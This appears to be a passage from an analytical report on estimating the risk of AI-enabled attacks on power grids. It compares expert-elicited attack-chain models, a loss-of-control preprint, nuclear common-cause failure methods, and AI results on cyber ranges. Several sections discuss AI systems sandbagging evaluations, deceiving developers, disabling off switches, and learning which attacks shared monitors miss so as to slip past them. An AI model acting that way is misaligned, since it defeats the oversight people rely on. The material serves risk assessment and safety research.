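Whether this error affects the SaferAI models depends on how the experts understood the questions. The ATT&CK tactics have no fixed order and attackers may repeat them, so success at one step doesn't imply success at the steps listed before it. For example, an attacker can map a network without first securing a lasting foothold in it. But an expert told that "the previous step succeeded" may assume that all the earlier steps did too. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues describe the estimates as conditional on "previous steps", in the plural. If the experts read the questions that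 way, they gave the probabilities that the chain rule requires.

### What a shared score and one expert at a time add

The models also capture some of the dependence between steps by making the estimates depend on how well the AI does on a standard test. Murray and colleagues use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that the AI has to find, exploit or repair. Experts estimate each factor for an attacker whose AI can solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

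Fixing the AI's score, like sorting systems into strong and weak ones, removes some of the dependence between stages that comes from the AI's ability. Some remains because skill at puzzles is only a rough guide to skill at sabotage. Dependence from other causes also remains. For example, a power company that is slow to repair its firewall may also be slow to react to alarms.

The score can also be too low, which would affect every step. Testers may fail to bring out the AI's full ability, or the AI may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues warn that this would lead to underestimates in all their models at once, and that the probability of this happening could matter more than any other figure.

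The second feature is how Murray and colleagues combine estimates from experts who disagree. They run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every factor many times and records the resulting damage, and they take all the values in each run from a single expert. Suppose one expert gives two steps 80% each and another gives them 20% each. If a randomly chosen expert supplies the probability for each step, the chance of completing both averages 50% × 50%, or 25%. If the same expert supplies both probabilities, the chance is the average of 64% and 4%, or 34%. The answers of Carlsmith's reviewers showed the same effect.

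This method accounts for disagreement between experts better than for one expert's own uncertainty. An expert may be unsure whether AI helps real attackers at all, and that doubt affects her estimates for every step. Murray and colleagues mention that a shared variable or a copula could represent this dependence between estimates, but they left both out of the cyber models for simplicity.

They also don't model any connection between the number of attackers and the chance of success, though they expect a higher chance to attract more attackers. Suppose either 10 groups will each make one attempt with a 10% chance of success, or 30 groups will each make one with a 30% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected number of successes is five, the average of one and nine. Multiplying the average number of groups (20) by the average chance (20%) gives only four.

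AI could also encourage less skilled groups to attack, which would raise the number of attackers but lower their average chance of success. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success would then overestimate the number of successful attacks.

### Where the models may be too low or too high

These models treat each step of an attack as either a success or a failure. Suppose attackers plan to open breakers at 20 sites but reach only eight. Counting this as a failure leaves out real damage, while counting it as a success may include damage that never happened. Attackers can also get into a network but leave traces that make it harder to stay hidden later. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are missed when each step's probability depends only on whether earlier steps succeeded. This could make the estimated risk too high or too low.

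Each model follows one route to the damage. Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term, the probability that the event happens through a cause that isn't in the diagram. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity and don't claim to have listed every path. Their estimates therefore leave out the probability of damage through other routes, as does any chained estimate that omits those routes.

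For the infrastructure attacks, the gap may be smaller than it looks. The most skilled attackers use methods that are often unknown or varied, so Murray and colleagues prefer to keep steps such as "initial access" broad when modelling them. An expert who estimates a broad step can allow for stolen passwords, a bribed employee and a flaw in the firewall. Where a model lists alternative methods within a step, it combines them as if they were independent. Two methods with a 50% chance each then give a 75% chance that at least one works. If both depend on the same careless administrator, the true figure could be as low as 50%, so assuming independence can make an estimate too high.

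To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask how AI would change any probability that was already at least 85% without it. This can understate the effect of AI, but only by a limited amount. Raising one step from 85% to 100% increases the product by 18%. Even if a model had five such steps and AI made all of them certain, the product would rise by a factor of 1/0.85^5, or about 2.3. The rule also helps by keeping experts who shy away from high probabilities from lowering these steps.

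Other omissions make the estimates too high. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, although its developer may block some requests. They also leave out improvements that power companies might make in response to AI-assisted attacks. Murray and colleagues justify the second omission by saying that attackers probably adopt new tools faster than defenders.

Extreme damage is harder to include because the experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, not for the chance of an exceptionally costly one. Suppose 99 of 100 successful attacks cost $100 million each and one costs $100 billion. The average is about $1.1 billion, and over 90% of it comes from the worst attack. An expert who thinks mainly of typical attacks would put the average roughly ten times too low. For attacks on a power grid, this underestimate could matter more than the exact probability of any one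 step.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The experts considered only one of the nine models, in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand a ransom. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 such estimates, which took weeks or months.

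The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Even so, the disagreement suggests that some of the detail in these models is in the wrong place. The modellers split the probability of success into many steps but left each quantity as a single number, even though experts disagreed most about the quantities. For an attack started by an AI system, the number of attackers would depend on how many systems have harmful goals, which is probably the least certain factor.

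Some answers also suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value that was a third of the starting figure without AI, apparently overlooking that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight risk models, including both infrastructure models, only language models estimated the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They tested this approach by comparing it with the human panel on the ransomware model. The language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the language models did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

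Estimates that agree so closely on probabilities can still produce such different totals partly because the factors are multiplied. Three of the four factors are quantities: attackers, attempts and damage. If the language models put each of these at half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the human total. If they put each 70% lower, their total would be less than 3% of the human total.

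The language models also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. Murray and colleagues calculate the average of a quantity as:

Average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI, the best guess for the damage is $10 million, with a range from zero to $100 million and an average of about $23 million. For attackers with AI, a language model raises the best guess to $12 million but gives a range of only $5 million to $19 million, so the average falls to $12 million. Murray and colleagues think this partly explains two odd results, in which AI seemed to lower the risk from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Both infrastructure models showed an increase in risk, but narrow ranges could have made the estimated increase too small.

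According to the language models' explanations, sophisticated exploits were the bottleneck in attacks on large infrastructure. In their account, the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, could not yet help much with such exploits, but an AI that solved all the tasks probably could. As AI improved, the estimated number of attackers rose more for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less. This would make sense if AI leads more groups to try a difficult target before it makes them good enough to succeed.

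These results are weak evidence about real attacks. AI systems have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the state of the art Murray and colleagues describe is out of date. The comparison with human experts covered criminals and small companies, and the language models' accuracy may be different for states and power grids. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

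The figures for attacks without AI have somewhat better support, because they draw on real incidents and an expert reviewed each model. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which shows that he was paying attention and could spot some errors, but such a small test can't show how accurate the remaining figures were.

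### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

Many AI companies have published thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they promise to add safeguards or take other measures. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) review the thresholds for hacking and object that most are yes-or-no limits with vague wording and no probabilities. One threshold they review, from the AI company Magic, applies if a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". Two people could agree that the chance was 10% and still disagree about whether that was substantial.

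Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to replace such wording with probabilities, which an analyst would estimate from tests, past incidents and expert judgement. They prefer these networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulations, which they say usually need a lot of historical data. The contrast with Monte Carlo is less sharp than they suggest, since Murray and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the results of their own Bayesian network, with experts' ranges in place of historical data.

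The two approaches differ mainly in how they handle new evidence. Jackson and colleagues want a network that updates all its probabilities when an analyst learns something about one variable. In the common-factor example, learning that a system can get access would raise the estimated chance that it could evade oversight from 30% to 47%, because a system that can get access is more likely to be strong. Murray and colleagues say the SaferAI network can estimate the probability of a whole attack, but not how success at one step changes the probability of another.

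An analyst could learn more from a partial attack with a fuller network model than with a chain of stages that ends in mass harm. Suppose an AI system breaks into a power company's office network and an employee then stops it. In the chain, the attack counts only as a failure. With the network model, the analyst could use the break-in to raise the estimate of the system's skill and the employee's intervention to raise the estimate of the company's defences.

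The fuller network needs more information, though, and Jackson and colleagues admit that there may not be enough. They also note that nobody has objective data for testing a model of intolerable AI risk. Their case study is about phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or installing malware), and they give no estimate for infrastructure. Phishing is much easier to study because it happens constantly and researchers can test how often people fall for it.

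They also criticise companies for focusing on rare, extreme events, such as an AI system taking over a well-defended network entirely on its own. They would rather break the threats into parts that analysts can monitor across several scenarios, which should give earlier warning of changes in AI ability. But the harm from a national blackout depends on many parts failing together, so analysts who monitor each part also need a model of how they combine. Bayesian networks can represent this too. Jackson and colleagues cite Khakzad and colleagues, who used these networks to model how a small failure in one unit of an industrial plant can spread to others and become a disaster.

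### From one power company to a hundred

The two infrastructure models each describe an attack on a single company. The $100 billion attack GovAI describes is much larger, with around 100 million people losing power for a week. The worst recorded cyberattack on a grid was roughly one ten-thousandth of that size, which is equivalent to about 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

GovAI's figures imply a cost of about $140 per person per day, so an attack that left 100,000 people without power for a day would cost about $14 million. This is roughly the scale of the attack on a small company in the SaferAI models. It is far below the Californian threshold of $1 billion, though the attack could still pass the separate threshold of 50 deaths. The calculation is rough, because a long or widespread outage probably costs more per person per day than a short local one, but it suggests that a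 model of attacks on small companies is of little use for estimating the chance of mass harm. The attack on a large company, with billions of dollars in losses, would pass the $1 billion threshold.

According to GovAI, the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack is coordinating it across many targets. If a company with 500,000 customers supplies about a million people, the attackers would have to cut power to the customers of 100 such companies for a week. They would need to break into all of the companies' systems, adapt to different equipment, stay hidden until everything was ready, and strike at about the same time. They would also have to stop engineers from restoring the power within a day or two.

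Staying hidden at all 100 companies would be hard. If the attackers have a 90% chance of remaining undiscovered at each company while they prepare, and discovery at one company is independent of discovery at the others, the chance that no company discovers them is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. To have an even chance of staying hidden everywhere, they would need a chance of more than 99% at each company. A single discovery could ruin the plan if the company warned the others.

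Companies that use the same monitoring software may all miss the same intruder. Suppose an intruder has a 90% chance of staying hidden at one company. If the same unknown factor decides the outcome at all 100 companies, the chance of staying hidden at all of them is also 90%. Depending on how the companies' outcomes are related, that chance can range from almost zero to 90%.

An attack can cause great damage without succeeding everywhere. The table shows the chance that an attack blacks out at least a given number of 100 companies. In one column, the outcomes are independent, and in the other, they share a single cause, so the attack succeeds at all the companies or at none.

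| Chance at each company | Companies needed | Independent | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 40 | 98% | 50% |
| 50% | At least 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 10% | At least 10 | 55% | 10% |
| 10% | At least 60 | Almost 0% | 10% |

If attackers target 100 companies and have a 50% chance of blacking out each one, they can expect to black out 50. If the outcomes are independent, they will almost certainly black out at least 40 but are unlikely to reach 60. If the attacks all succeed or all fail together, the chance of reaching either number is 50%. Dependence between targets can therefore make the most destructive attacks more likely and smaller ones less likely.

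The last row is the most relevant to a national blackout, because a 10% chance of success at each company is a less extreme assumption than 50%, and the attackers need far more successes than they can expect. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the probability of that many successes is negligible, so nearly all the risk comes from whatever the companies have in common.

A shared cause can raise the chance of a widespread blackout even if it doesn't fully determine whether each attack succeeds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the companies have a common flaw, which gives the attackers an 80% chance of success at each one. Without the flaw, their chance at each is 6.3%, so the average is still 10%. The chance of blacking out at least 60 companies is now about 5%, almost exactly the chance that the flaw exists. The chance of blacking out at least ten falls from 55% to about 15%.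 An analyst estimating the risk of a national blackout should therefore spend more time on common flaws than on the average chance of breaking into one company.

The SaferAI method doesn't address this question directly. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which can reach hundreds or thousands of possible targets, from an attack on one target, and they calculate the probability that a single attack succeeds. In the small power company scenario, the attackers get in through a flaw in a widely sold firewall. The same flaw could let them into other companies that use the firewall, but the model counts the damage at only one company.

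Multiplying the damage from one attack by the number of successes also assumes that each outage does the same damage however many others occur. If one power company fails, its neighbours may supply electricity and send repair crews, but if 60 fail together, there may be too few neighbours left to help. The total damage can then be more than 60 times that of a single outage. Expected damage therefore depends on whether the successes occur together, as does the chance of a national blackout.

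AI could make coordination easier, because many copies of one system could attack different companies at the same time, with less need for large teams of skilled people. The copies might also share weaknesses, so a defence that stopped one could stop all of them. Both effects make the outcomes at different companies more alike, and testing the system against a single company would not measure either effect.

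## Models of failing safeguards, and what reliability engineering adds

Safeguards can share weaknesses, just as copies of an AI system can. If two monitoring programs rely on the same model, a trick that fools one may also fool the other, so the second may add little protection.

Unlike the SaferAI models, *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) covers both human attackers and AI systems that act against people's wishes. It estimates a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. It includes infrastructure collapse as one of six consequences. The preprint, posted in June 2026, is not peer-reviewed.

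### One path from deception to infrastructure collapse

The preprint presents the risk as a bowtie diagram, with six threats on the left, loss of control at the knot in the middle, and six consequences on the right. The threats are an AI system that rapidly improves itself, one that seeks power, one that deceives its developers about its goals, one that no longer accepts correction, one that disables its off switch, and people who use AI as a weapon. Two or three safeguards stand between each threat and the loss of control, and more stand between the loss of control and each consequence.

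The table follows the deception threat through to infrastructure collapse, using the preprint's central figures.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| A system deceives its developers about its goals | 20% | 20% |
| Training it to accept correction fails | 60% | 12% |
| Monitoring it and inspecting its internal workings fail | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment methods designed for very capable systems fail, and people lose control | 45% | 2.7% |
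| Redundant and decentralised infrastructure fails to limit the damage | 45% | 1.2% |
| Oversight and safety monitoring fail to limit the damage | 50% | 0.6% |

The other five threats each add 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to the chance of losing control, which brings the total to 12.4%. The simulation gives a slightly higher figure, 12.8%, because some of the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. The last two safeguards in the table are the same for every threat, so the overall chance of infrastructure collapse is 12.8% × 45% × 50%, or 2.9%. About a fifth of this comes from people using AI as a weapon, which would not count as an AI-started attack.

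The 50% in the last row may be too low, because by then the system has got past its developers' monitoring. If the later oversight relies on the same monitoring, it will almost certainly fail too. Raising the 50% to 100% doubles the path's probability to 1.2%.

Little evidence supports many of the inputs. The 60% failure rate for confining an AI system to a sealed computing environment comes partly from an online account of role-playing games, in which a player posing as the AI often persuaded a human guard to release it. For several other figures, the preprint's appendix says that no source gives the number directly. The preprint notes that its result agrees with published expert estimates, but many of its inputs come from the same experts, including Carlsmith, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

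The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a 10-point scale, but its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the expected severity is about 14, which is off the scale because the model adds up the severities of consequences that can occur together. The 1.85 figure therefore doesn't support the preprint's conclusion that safeguards would contain most of the harm after a loss of control.

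### Two assumptions with opposite effects

The preprint assumes that the threats hardly overlap, so it adds the probabilities of the six paths. This gives a 12.4% chance of losing control, the highest total those probabilities allow. The chance would be 11.8% if the paths were independent and 2.7% if they overlapped as much as possible.

The assumption also conflicts with the preprint's own figures. The six threats' central probabilities add up to 89%, and the upper ends of their ranges add up to 128%, which is impossible for events that cannot occur together. Some overlap is likely anyway, because a system that seeks power has an obvious reason to deceive its developers.

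The second assumption, that safeguards fail independently, probably makes the estimate too low. The three safeguards against deception have a 13.5% chance of all failing if they fail independently. Without that assumption, the bounds on joint probabilities allow anything from 0 to 45%. Using the upper bound for all six threats would raise the estimated chance of losing control to 38%, about three times the preprint's figure. The preprint says that correlated failures could make its estimate too low.

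The same safeguard can also appear under several threats, so only 11 different safeguards fill the model's 17 places for safeguards against a loss of control. Alignment methods for very capable systems appear under self-improvement, deception and refusal of correction. If these methods work or fail against all three threats together, the chance of losing control is 6.6% when they work and 19.5% when they fail. Both figures lie outside the preprint's 90% interval, although the average is still 12.4% because the model adds the paths together.

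### Why the interval is so narrow

The preprint gives fairly wide ranges for individual inputs, such as 15 to 30% for the chance of deception. But its Monte Carlo simulation draws each value independently, so most of the 1,000 runs combine some high values with some low ones, and the errors partly cancel.

Suppose six paths each contribute two percentage points to the total, give or take half a point. If their errors are independent, the total of 12 points is typically off by 0.5 × √6, or about 1.2 points. If all six errors go in the same direction, the total is off by three points.

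Errors here are likely to be in the same direction, because an analyst who underestimates how capable AI will become will probably rate most of the threats too low and trust most of the safeguards too much. In the preprint's sensitivity test, the chance of losing control is 8.2% with all six threats at the bottom of their ranges and 17.9% with all six at the top.

That test uses the ends of the ranges, so its results should be wider than a 90% interval. A fairer comparison keeps the preprint's ranges and changes only whether the inputs move together.

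| Inputs that vary | How they vary | 90% interval for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| All threats and safeguards | Independently, as in the preprint | 11.3 to 14.4% |
| Threats only | All together | 9.6 to 16.4% |
| All threats and safeguards | All together | 6.4 to 23.5% |

The last interval is more than five times as wide as the preprint's. It is based on the assumption that one hidden factor controls every input, which overstates the dependence between inputs, so a realistic width probably lies between those in the first and last rows. Murray and colleagues preserved some of this dependence by taking all the values in each run from one expert.

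The preprint's interval is narrow largely because it combines many inputs. An analyst could narrow it further by splitting each threat into four smaller ones with separate ranges, without learning anything new about AI. The preprint nonetheless treats the narrow interval as a sign of consistency and contrasts it with a survey in which experts' answers ranged from 10 to 80%.

### How nuclear engineers came to model shared causes

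Engineers who assessed nuclear reactors faced the same problem decades earlier. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea of multiplying probabilities along a chain of failures to a 1953 memo at General Electric. The company gave up on realistic figures within eight months, partly because its staff struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail.

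In the 1960s, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. Bartel reports that the regulator at the time blamed the size of the error on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail through one shared cause. His example is two pumps that break down because someone maintained both incorrectly.

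The Reactor Safety Study tried to do better, and NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* page lists an appendix on such failures. Seven months before the study's final version appeared, a fire showed how much damage a single cause could do. On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a foam seal around some cables, according to NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The fire spread along the cables. It disabled every emergency core cooling system for one reactor and most of those for another, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry.

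The reactor core did not melt. An NRC bulletin describes how the operators found other ways to lower the pressure in the first reactor and supply it with water. The NRC then estimated how close the plant had come to a meltdown, and published the calculation in NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). It is a chained estimate. During the most dangerous period, the core would have melted only if the operators had failed at four things within about two hours:

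| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Restarting a steam-driven pump | 40% |
| Keeping a relief valve working, or repairing one | 6% |
| Repairing a backup system that could pump in water | 40% |
| Opening a bypass that would send more water to the reactor | 30% |

These multiply to about 0.3%. One such fire had occurred in roughly 200 years of combined reactor operation, so the NRC estimated the yearly chance of a meltdown after a fire at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor. This was a fifth of the chance from all the other causes in the study. The study's draft included no figure for such fires, so it left out an alternative route to a meltdown.

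The calculation handles the main shared cause well. The fire damaged several systems at once, so the NRC started from the damaged plant and considered what could still go wrong. Multiplying the systems' ordinary failure rates would have given a far smaller number. But the four remaining failures could also have shared a cause, because smoke, confusion or a shortage of staff could have slowed every repair. The NRC assumed that enough people were available to work on several repairs at once.

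It also tested the effect of three of the repair times all being wrong in the same direction. Making them 50% longer raised the 0.3% to about 1%, and shortening them by the same factor lowered it to 0.04%. At about 1%, fires would be as likely to cause a meltdown as everything else in the study combined.

### Between independence and certainty

The Union of Concerned Scientists had a more basic objection to the draft study. It took a real incident in which seven sets of three safeguards had failed, applied what it understood to be the study's method, and got a probability of 1 in 10^20. The NRC replied that this misused the method, which was meant to find the most likely causes of an accident. It said a meltdown usually needed only a few failures, so a sequence as long as the one in the example would add almost nothing to the total probability of a meltdown.

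This is a reasonable defence of the total risk estimate, because a long chain adds little to the total if much shorter routes lead to the same harm. But it doesn't help an analyst who needs the probability of the long chain itself, such as someone estimating the chance of an AI-started attack.

For groups of similar parts, the study sometimes used a probability between those for complete independence and complete dependence. In one example, a technician might set four safety channels incorrectly. If the chance of a mistake on one channel is 1 in 1,000 and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all four wrong is 1 in a trillion. If one mistake always leads to the other three, that chance is 1 in 1,000. The study's method for loosely connected failures takes the geometric mean of the two, √(10⁻³ × 10⁻¹²), which is about 3 in 100 million.

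For closely connected failures, it assumed that a technician who had set one channel incorrectly was much more likely to repeat the mistake on the next. This gave a probability of about 3 in 100,000, a thousand times the figure for loosely connected failures. The NRC could check the choice of method against records. Of 303 recorded failures, three involved four incorrectly set channels. Combined with a general error rate of 1 in 1,000, this suggests a probability of about 1 in 100,000. That is near the figure for closely connected failures and ten million times the figure for independent ones.

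These records were enough to rule out independence, even with only three cases and an approximate general error rate. Nobody has similar records for AI systems that evade several safeguards in an attack on infrastructure.

Outside experts reviewed the study for the NRC in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). They concluded that its error ranges were much too narrow, partly because it could not quantify common-cause failures. They could not tell whether its estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. Poor treatment of common causes might have made the estimate too low, but the study also gave operators little credit for improvising as they had at Browns Ferry, which raised the estimate.

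The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. But Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely where there was enough data or expertise. Their criticism also applies to the 2026 preprint. An interval that leaves out shared errors is too narrow, even if the central estimate is about right.

### The beta-factor model

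Later work gave engineers several standard ways to include common causes. The simplest is the beta-factor model. Suppose that two similar safeguards each have a probability q of failing when needed. The model assigns a share β of those failures to a shared cause and the rest to causes that affect only one safeguard:

q = βq + (1 − β)q

The shared cause disables both safeguards, and it occurs with probability βq. Otherwise, both fail only if each has a separate failure. The separate failures are independent, so the probability of this is (1 − β)q multiplied by itself. Adding the two possibilities gives:

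P(both fail) = ((1 − β)q)² + βq

If the safeguards were independent, the answer would be q². Dividing the formula by q² shows how many times higher the true risk is:

P(both fail) / q² = (1 − β)² + β/q

The second term becomes very large when q is small. The table uses β = 0.1, meaning one failure in ten comes from the shared cause.

| Chance that each safeguard fails | Both fail if independent | Both fail with β = 0.1 | Increase |
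|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25.25% | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 1% | 1.81% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.108% | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 times |

Dependence therefore matters most where each safeguard seems reliable. If two monitoring programs each miss half of all attacks, an analyst who ignores a modest shared weakness will still get the chance that both miss an attack nearly right. If each misses only 1%, the same analyst will put that chance at 1 in 10,000 when it is about 1 in 900.

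This does not depend on the choice of β. Even if two safeguards always fail together, the true risk is only twice the figure calculated by assuming independence when each fails half the time, but 100 times that figure when each fails 1% of the time.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains that the model assumes a shared cause disables every safeguard in the group. If a company adds a third monitor that also misses 1% of attacks, the chance that they all fail drops only from 0.108% to 0.100%. An analyst who assumed independence would expect 1 in a million. The company would gain more from a different kind of safeguard, such as a physical limit on what the system can switch off.

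The simple formula works best when failures are rare. If each safeguard fails more than about 53% of the time, the formula gives a lower probability of both failing than assuming independence would, even though a shared cause should raise that probability. A more exact version counts separate failures only in cases where the shared cause is absent. For the table's first row, it gives 26.3% instead of 25.25%.

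The preprint's central estimates of its safeguards' failure rates are 40 to 70%, so a modest shared cause of failure would not change its overall estimate much. For three safeguards that each fail half the time, a β of 0.1 raises the chance that all three fail from 12.5% to about 15%. Assuming independence would be far more dangerous in a company's safety report that multiplied several 1% failure rates and concluded that an attack was almost impossible.

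### Choosing beta for AI safeguards

Reactor engineers can estimate β from experience. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' event and failure reports for common-cause failures and enter them in a database, according to an NRC report. O'Connor and Mosleh write in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* that this database supports one of the most widely used models, which estimates common-cause failures from the ratio between past common-cause and independent failures.

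Another NRC report notes that when an agency inspection finds a fault at a plant, much of the added risk often comes from the possibility of common-cause failure, in which the same problem affects similar equipment. A later NRC report warns that engineers can also overestimate this risk when they are unsure how to group components. For example, two pumps from the same manufacturer may have little else in common if different people maintain them in different buildings.

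An analyst of AI safeguards could borrow the grouping step even without failure records. Components belong in the same group if they share features such as a design, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew. AI safeguards might instead share an underlying model, training data, a developer or a log file. Even a monitoring program and a human reviewer belong in the same group if the reviewer sees only what the program flags.

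Testers could get a rough value for β by running the same simulated attacks against two monitors and counting how many each one misses and how many both miss. This would take many attacks if the monitors were good. With a failure rate of 1% each and a β of 0.1, both would miss only about one attack in 900, so testers would need more than 9,000 attacks to expect ten shared misses. With only 500 attacks, they would probably see none and might wrongly conclude that the monitors fail independently.

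A larger difference from reactors is that an AI system may respond to its safeguards. It could wait until a monitor was offline or avoid the words that trigger an alert, whereas a pump's failure isn't timed to coincide with repairs to the backup pump. If two monitors together miss about one attack in 900, a system that picks attacks at random will get past them about that often. A system that learns which attacks they miss could get past them nearly every time, even though the monitors and their measured failure rates were the same.

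An AI system's response to safeguards could also reduce the risk. A system that expects to be caught may not try, and one that overestimates a monitor may avoid an attack that would have worked. People respond too, as the operators did during the Browns Ferry fire. An employee who notices something odd may shut a system down after every automatic safeguard has failed. But the Browns Ferry operators had hours to improvise, while an AI system could act within minutes and deliberately interfere with repairs.

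Testers can allow for part of this by letting the attacking system see which attempts each monitor caught and try again. If it finds a method that both monitors consistently miss, its chance of getting past both is close to 100%, however low their failure rates on random attacks.

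## Controlled tests of AI systems on multi-step attacks

Testers can measure part of a chain by letting an AI system attack a cyber range and recording how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has built several ranges for this. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

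The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which makes it closer to an infrastructure attack. Zero Energy simulates a research company with much stronger defences, and AISI planted no route through it for the attacker to find. In all three, AISI tells the model to attack.

| Model | Range | Attempts that finished |
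|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10, with an average of 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10, with an average of 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
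| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the GPT models. The April figures are from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May figures are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Zero Energy results date from December 2026, and the counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The counts exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated technical fault cut short.

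### From finished attacks to a rate per step

Suppose that the 32 steps of The Last Ones are independent and equally hard, and that failing any of them ends the attempt. If p is the chance of passing one step, the chance of finishing is p^32. The two Mythos Preview results then give:

3 in 10: p = 0.3^(1/32) = 96.3%

6 in 10: p = 0.6^(1/32) = 98.4%

A cautious analyst might have guessed a 90% chance of success at each of the 32 steps, which doesn't look pessimistic but gives an overall chance of 0.9^32, or about 3%. The April version succeeded about 9 times as often as that, and the newer one about 17 times as often.

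The size of this error depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. AISI also groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. Over nine stages, an overall success rate of 3 in 10 corresponds to 87.5% per stage, and 6 in 10 to 94.5%. A guess of 90% per stage gives 39% overall, between the two results. The same guess is therefore much more accurate with nine stages than with 32, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's complaint about long lists.

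These rates also depend on how long the model may keep trying. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A model that fails at a step can try again, so 96.3% is not its chance of getting a step right on the first try. The shared token limit also makes the steps dependent on each other, because a model that uses most of its tokens on an early step has fewer left for later ones.

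The average number of completed steps gives a rough test of whether the steps are equally hard. If Mythos Preview had a 96.3% chance of completing each step, its failed attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average. It averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, so its seven failures must have averaged nearly 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, although a model with that average would finish about one attempt in five if all steps were equally hard. Both results suggest that some of the hardest steps come late in the attack. The evidence is weak, though, because a model with a one-in-five chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about one time in ten.

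When a model gets stuck early in a test, its ability at later stages can go unmeasured, as happened in Cooling Tower. The April version of Mythos Preview did not finish the test, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. An analyst who took the failure as evidence of poor industrial skills would have assigned a low probability to a stage the model never reached.

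Cooling Tower already includes office computers, so multiplying the newer version's 60% on The Last Ones by its 30% on Cooling Tower would count some of the same obstacles twice. It would also be a mistake to use the product, 18%, as an estimate for an attack that starts in an office network and ends in a control system.

### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 65% for the model's true chance of finishing. Six successes give 26 to 88%. The corresponding success rates per step are 91.9 to 98.7% and 95.9 to 99.6%. The per-step ranges look more precise only because small differences per step become large over 32 steps.

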